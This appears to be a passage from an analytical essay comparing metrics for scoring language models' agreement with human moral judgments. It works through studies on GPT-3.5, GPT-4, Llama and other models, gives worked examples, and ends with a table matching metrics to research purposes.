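| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better model |
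|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels matched | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | A |
| Expected hit rate for single people | 0.81 | 0.71 | A |
| Pearson's r | 0.88 | 0.98 | B |
| Average gap in proportions | 0.19 | 0.075 | B |

A matches more majority labels than B because a label depends only on whether a share is above or below one half. B's shares are narrowly on the wrong side in scenarios 3 and 4. If they moved by six percentage points, to 0.51 and 0.49, B would match all six labels. A's shares in the same two scenarios differ from the human shares by 40 and 45 points, but this doesn't reduce the number of labels it matches.

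The expected hit rate is the probability that one reply from the model matches the answer of a person picked at random. If h is the human share and q is the model's, then

hit rate = h·q + (1 − h)(1 − q)

In scenario 1, this gives 0.95 for A and 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86 for B. A model gets the best hit rate by giving the majority verdict every time. A does this, so no model without information about the individual could beat its overall hit rate of 0.81. Even a model that reproduced the human shares perfectly would score 0.75. B scores lower than A about half because of its two wrong labels and half because it varies its answers.

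B has the higher correlation because its shares rise and fall almost in proportion to people's. A gives the same answer to scenario 3, which divided people, as to scenario 1, where nearly everyone agreed. B puts scenarios 3 and 4 in the wrong order, but the human shares for those two are close, so the mistake barely lowers r.

B also has the smaller average gap, and its gap is never more than 0.15. A's gap on each scenario equals the share of people in the minority, so about three-quarters of A's total gap comes from the two contested scenarios.

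Without scenarios 3 and 4, both models would match every label, both correlations would exceed 0.99, and the average gaps would be 0.075 and 0.05. Only the hit rate would still differ clearly between the models, at 0.925 for A and 0.82 for B.

Even two ways of counting verdicts can give different results. The three-way scoring of Nie and colleagues treats shares from 0.4 to 0.6 as ambiguous. Under this scoring, B matches people on all six scenarios and A on only four.

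### GPT-3.5 at 0.95 and at 20%

*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two "apparently conflicting results" from 2023. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated highly with people's, while Nie and colleagues found less than 50% agreement for models of the same period. Both groups tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. It reached r = 0.95 in Dillion and colleagues' study but matched the human category on only 20.2% of Nie and colleagues' 62 dilemmas.

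These models are long out of date, but their results show how to separate the effect of the metric from that of the scenarios. To see the effect of the metric, one can keep the dilemmas fixed and compare several scores:

| Model | Three-way match | Rates a "yes" dilemma above a "no" dilemma | Average gap in proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 32.3% | 67% of the time | 0.30 |
| text-davinci-002, optimized prompt | 40.4% | 46% of the time | 0.28 |
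| text-davinci-003 | 20.2% | 61% of the time | 0.51 |

The middle column covers only the dilemmas on which people were not divided, and guessing would score 50%.

The match rate fell by more than a third from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, while the ability to rank dilemmas fell only slightly. This may be because the newer model called nearly everything impermissible. A program that always answered "no" would match 16% of the human categories. A general shift towards "no" lowers the match rate and widens the gap between model and human judgments, but it can leave the order of the dilemmas unchanged.

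The optimized prompt had the opposite effect. Nie and colleagues used software that generated 200 candidate prompts and picked one using five example dilemmas. The chosen prompt described the person answering as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. It raised the match rate by eight points and slightly narrowed the gap, but the model then ranked dilemmas no better than chance. The prompt may have moved more answers into the ambiguous band, where 29 of the 62 human labels lie. The drop in ranking accuracy could also be partly due to chance, because only ten dilemmas had a clear "no".

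The choice of metric can't explain the whole contrast with 0.95, because text-davinci-003 did poorly on these dilemmas by every measure in the table. Holding the model and the metric fixed shows the effect of the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini's ratings are on the same side of neutral as the human mean for all 30 of Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios, which come from the 2023 set. None of those human means is close to neutral, so the model would almost certainly score 100% under three-way scoring. With the same cut-offs, it matched people on only 13 of Sauter and Schirmer's 20 dilemmas.

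The prompts also differed. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 sixteen rated examples before the test, while Nie and colleagues gave none in their main comparison. The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-3.5 could tell kind acts from cruel ones, but it was much worse at judging dilemmas in which every option does some harm.

### Three metrics, three winners

Newer models also change places when the metric changes. Sauter and Schirmer scored 22 models on their 20 dilemmas in several ways, and a different model came first on each of these three:

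| Model | Three-way agreement | Average gap in proportions | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | **0.65** | 0.273 | 2.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | **0.240** | 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 1.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.412 | 3.44 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.30 | 0.252 | **0.74** |

Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, has the best cross-entropy of all 22 models but is tied for the lowest agreement. It avoids cross-entropy's heaviest penalties because it is rarely confident. Sauter and Schirmer attribute its indecision to random noise rather than to any recognition that a dilemma is hard. In support of this, a program that always gave both options a probability of 0.5 would have a cross-entropy of 0.69 (assuming the paper uses natural logarithms), which is better than any model in the study.

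### Averages and individuals in the family-values survey

In the family-values data of Dillion and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had the higher correlation with each country's average answers, but Llama 3.3 70B had the lower squared error. The same was true when answers were pooled over all 32 countries: GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.68 and a squared error of 0.25, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.52 and a squared error of 0.23.

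The three-part formula for squared error explains why. The part that comes from scatter is

2·s_h·s_m·(1 − r)

so it grows with s_m, the spread of the model's own estimates. GPT-4.1's estimates were more widely spread than Llama's, so for the country averages its scatter part is larger (about 0.40 against 0.33), despite its better correlation.

A researcher who already has some human answers can correct the spread. If every estimate moves towards the overall average by the best fraction, the squared error falls to

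s_h²·(1 − r²)

For the country averages, the human variance is about 0.41 and the correlations are 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama. Linear calibration would therefore leave a mean squared error of 0.26 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for Llama, so GPT-4.1 has both the higher correlation and the lower error. Llama is the better choice for someone who has no human data and must use the raw estimates, while GPT-4.1 is better for someone who can calibrate them, provided that the same correction works for new questions.

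The results for separate countries show another reversal. Llama's estimates of average answers were among its five most accurate in India and South Africa, but its persona predictions for individuals in those two countries were among its five least accurate. If a model gives the same answer m to everyone in a country, then

average squared error for individuals = (country mean − m)² + variance among individuals

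The model's individual error will be large in a country where people disagree widely, even if it predicts the average exactly. This may explain the reversal, although the researchers also used a different prompt for each task.

A model can also get better at matching the distribution of human judgments while getting worse at predicting individual people's judgments. In the data of Ahn and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 brought the spread of its predictions closer to that of humans, but the predictions contained less information about each person.

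### Same verdicts, different features

A model can match people's verdicts while weighing the features of a scenario differently. Machidon and colleagues found a sign of this in the reasons that models chose, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdicts. Comparing verdicts on scenarios with and without a feature is a more direct test.

Nie and colleagues did this for five features of their dilemmas: whether the harm is a means to an end or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, whether the harm would have happened anyway, whether the agent benefits, and whether the action targets the source of the danger or its potential victims. In one dilemma, a demolition expert can stop a teenager from accidentally setting off explosives only by dropping a cinder block on his head. The harm is a means, it involves personal force, and the teenager would have died anyway. Here,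 72% of people said the act was permissible.

The effect of a feature is the difference between two averages:

effect = average share of "permissible" with the feature − average share without it

This invented example shows what the calculation adds:

| Harm would happen anyway | Personal force | People: "permissible" | Model: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | 0.55 |
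| No | No | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The model matches all four majority labels, its correlation with people is 0.96, and its average gap from them is 0.10. When the harm would happen anyway, the share of "permissible" judgments rises by 0.50 for both people and the model. Personal force lowers that share by 0.20 for people and 0.40 for the model. The usual scores would not show that the model gives personal force twice as much weight as people do.

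In the real data, people were more willing to permit an act that also saved the agent's own life, while text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned towards acts that benefited only others. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance about personal force. People generally prefer harm as a side effect to harm as a means, but no model clearly did.

These effects are rough estimates. The dilemmas come from four papers, and those that involve personal force may differ from the rest in other ways too. With only 62 dilemmas, the estimates also depend heavily on chance.

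Chu and colleagues avoided most of these problems by changing only who was driving. They repeated an earlier study in which 325 Chinese participants read about a fatal crash in a partly automated car. The report blamed either the human driver or the automated system, and readers rated how far the driver, or the system and its manufacturer, had caused the death, on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4 answered the same questions in about 90 separate chats for each version:

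| | Human driver | Automated system | Difference in scale points | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.22 | 7.90 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 9.32 | 9.73 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

GPT-4's ratings were about two points higher than people's for both drivers, so its absolute error was large, but its ratings moved in the same direction as people's when the driver changed. Whether it was more biased against machines than people were depends on the metric. The difference between its ratings of the two drivers was smaller than people's in scale points but twice as large in standard deviations, because GPT-4's replies varied so little. Its ratings were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for a larger difference. GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference between the two drivers.

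### Agreement and sensitivity to context

Sauter and Schirmer tested how added context changes verdicts on their 20 dilemmas. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the suffering it would relieve, and a third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a relative. They measured the shift in verdicts as the probability of choosing to break the rule with the added context, minus the probability without it.

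All three additions made people more willing to break the rule, with an average shift of 0.12 for a close relationship, 0.11 for suffering and 0.08 for stated benefits. Most models responded most strongly to stated benefits, which had the smallest effect on people. One reason for the difference may be that the survey told participants to go with their gut feeling.

To compare models with people dilemma by dilemma, the researchers calculated Spearman's correlation between the model's shifts and the human shifts:

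| Model | Agreement without added context | Correlation of shifts: benefits | Correlation of shifts: suffering | Correlation of shifts: close relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

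OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only seven of the 20 dilemmas, but the shifts in its verdicts matched people's better than GPT-5.1's did for all three kinds of added context. In a dilemma about banning a controversial social media user, people's verdicts shifted moderately when the benefits were spelled out, while some models completely reversed theirs. When a scenario included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down, added context changed people's verdicts a lot but hardly affected the models'.

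In Sauter and Schirmer's data, models that agree more with people on the plain dilemmas also tend to respond to context more as people do, but there are clear exceptions. Across all 22 models, agreement has a correlation of about 0.61 with the average of a model's three shift correlations. Sauter and Schirmer call agreement and context sensitivity "largely detached" in one place and "partially decoupled" in another, and the second phrase fits their data better.

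The human shifts are also very noisy. If the 132 participants were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 people answered each one, and chance would give the shifts a standard deviation of about 0.11 across dilemmas. The paper's effect sizes imply observed standard deviations of about 0.11 for benefits, 0.15 for suffering and 0.16 for close relationships. Much of the variation that models are supposed to match may therefore be sampling error, especially for benefits, in which case even a perfect model would have a low correlation. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only six of the study's 66 correlations do.

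### Are human verdicts the right standard?

All of these metrics treat human answers as the standard. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that human verdicts are not moral ground truth, a set of correct answers for marking a model. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as answers from crowd workers or experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, regardless of the reference answer.

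Their argument starts from the claim that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. Turning their answers into one standard requires some method of combining them, but different methods give different results, and nothing settles which method is right. The combined verdicts can also contradict one another even if each person is consistent. Suppose three people consider a broken promise, and all of them think that breaking it was wrong only if the promise was binding and the excuse was poor:

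| | Was the promise binding? | Was the excuse poor? | Was breaking it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A model that matched all three majority labels would have perfect accuracy and an incoherent view.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. They call a model reasonable if its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. They make an exception for extreme cases, which they accept may have a right answer.

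Researchers can measure agreement between models and people without assuming that the people are right. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes normative benchmarks, which test whether a model meets a standard set by its developers, from descriptive ones, which compare its outputs with the observed distribution of human answers. A descriptive benchmark gives later moral debate a factual starting point, though it doesn't settle which answers are right. Nie and colleagues similarly report "agreement" instead of "accuracy" to avoid implying that more is better, and they note that people's moral intuitions contain biases that nobody would want a model to copy.

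This reply works well for research on human psychology when the goal is to predict what participants will say, because their answers are then the correct ones. For example, a model that stands in for participants should reproduce their harsher judgment of automated cars even if it is unfair, but a model that advises a court should do so only if the judgment is justified. An agreement score cannot show whether it is justified.

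Describing judgments by majority labels still requires combining people's answers. Comparing whole distributions of answers avoids this problem, but researchers must still decide whose answers to collect.

### Which metric suits which purpose

Agreement scores are least suited to evaluating moral advice. Dillion and colleagues warn that their results from numerical ratings may not carry over to explanations, advice or open-ended moral reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) tests some of these abilities more directly. Raters compared answers from people and models on tasks such as identifying the morally relevant features of a case, linking them to reasons, and noticing what further information would help. In its first study, every model did at least as well as people on every task. The models' advantage was largest in identifying relevant features and missing information, and smallest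 in linking features to reasons. This method also relies on human judgment, but raters judge the quality of an answer instead of its verdict. On average, about 72% of them agreed on which answer was best.

Someone using a model in place of survey participants may need only the average answer to each question, or may want to know how a change in a scenario affects people's answers. These goals require different metrics, so the table lists them separately.

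| Purpose | What the model must get right | Metric to use | Score that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing survey participants to estimate averages | The human mean for each scenario | Absolute or squared error, with the regression slope | A high correlation over scenarios that range from cruel to kind |
| Replacing survey participants in an experiment | How much a change in the scenario moves the human mean | The effect of the change, in scale points | Agreement on the unchanged scenarios |
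| Giving moral advice | Relevant features, sound reasons and consistent treatment of similar cases | Ratings of the reasoning and tests with changed scenarios; majority-vote accuracy only for near-unanimous cases | Majority-vote accuracy over all scenarios |
| Representing disagreement | The share of people who hold each view | Distributional distance at each consensus level, compared with an even spread | Majority-vote accuracy or the hit rate for single people |
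| Personalizing answers | How each person differs from the average | Per-participant prediction compared with the item-mean baseline, or de-meaned R² | Raw accuracy, or a human-like spread of answers |
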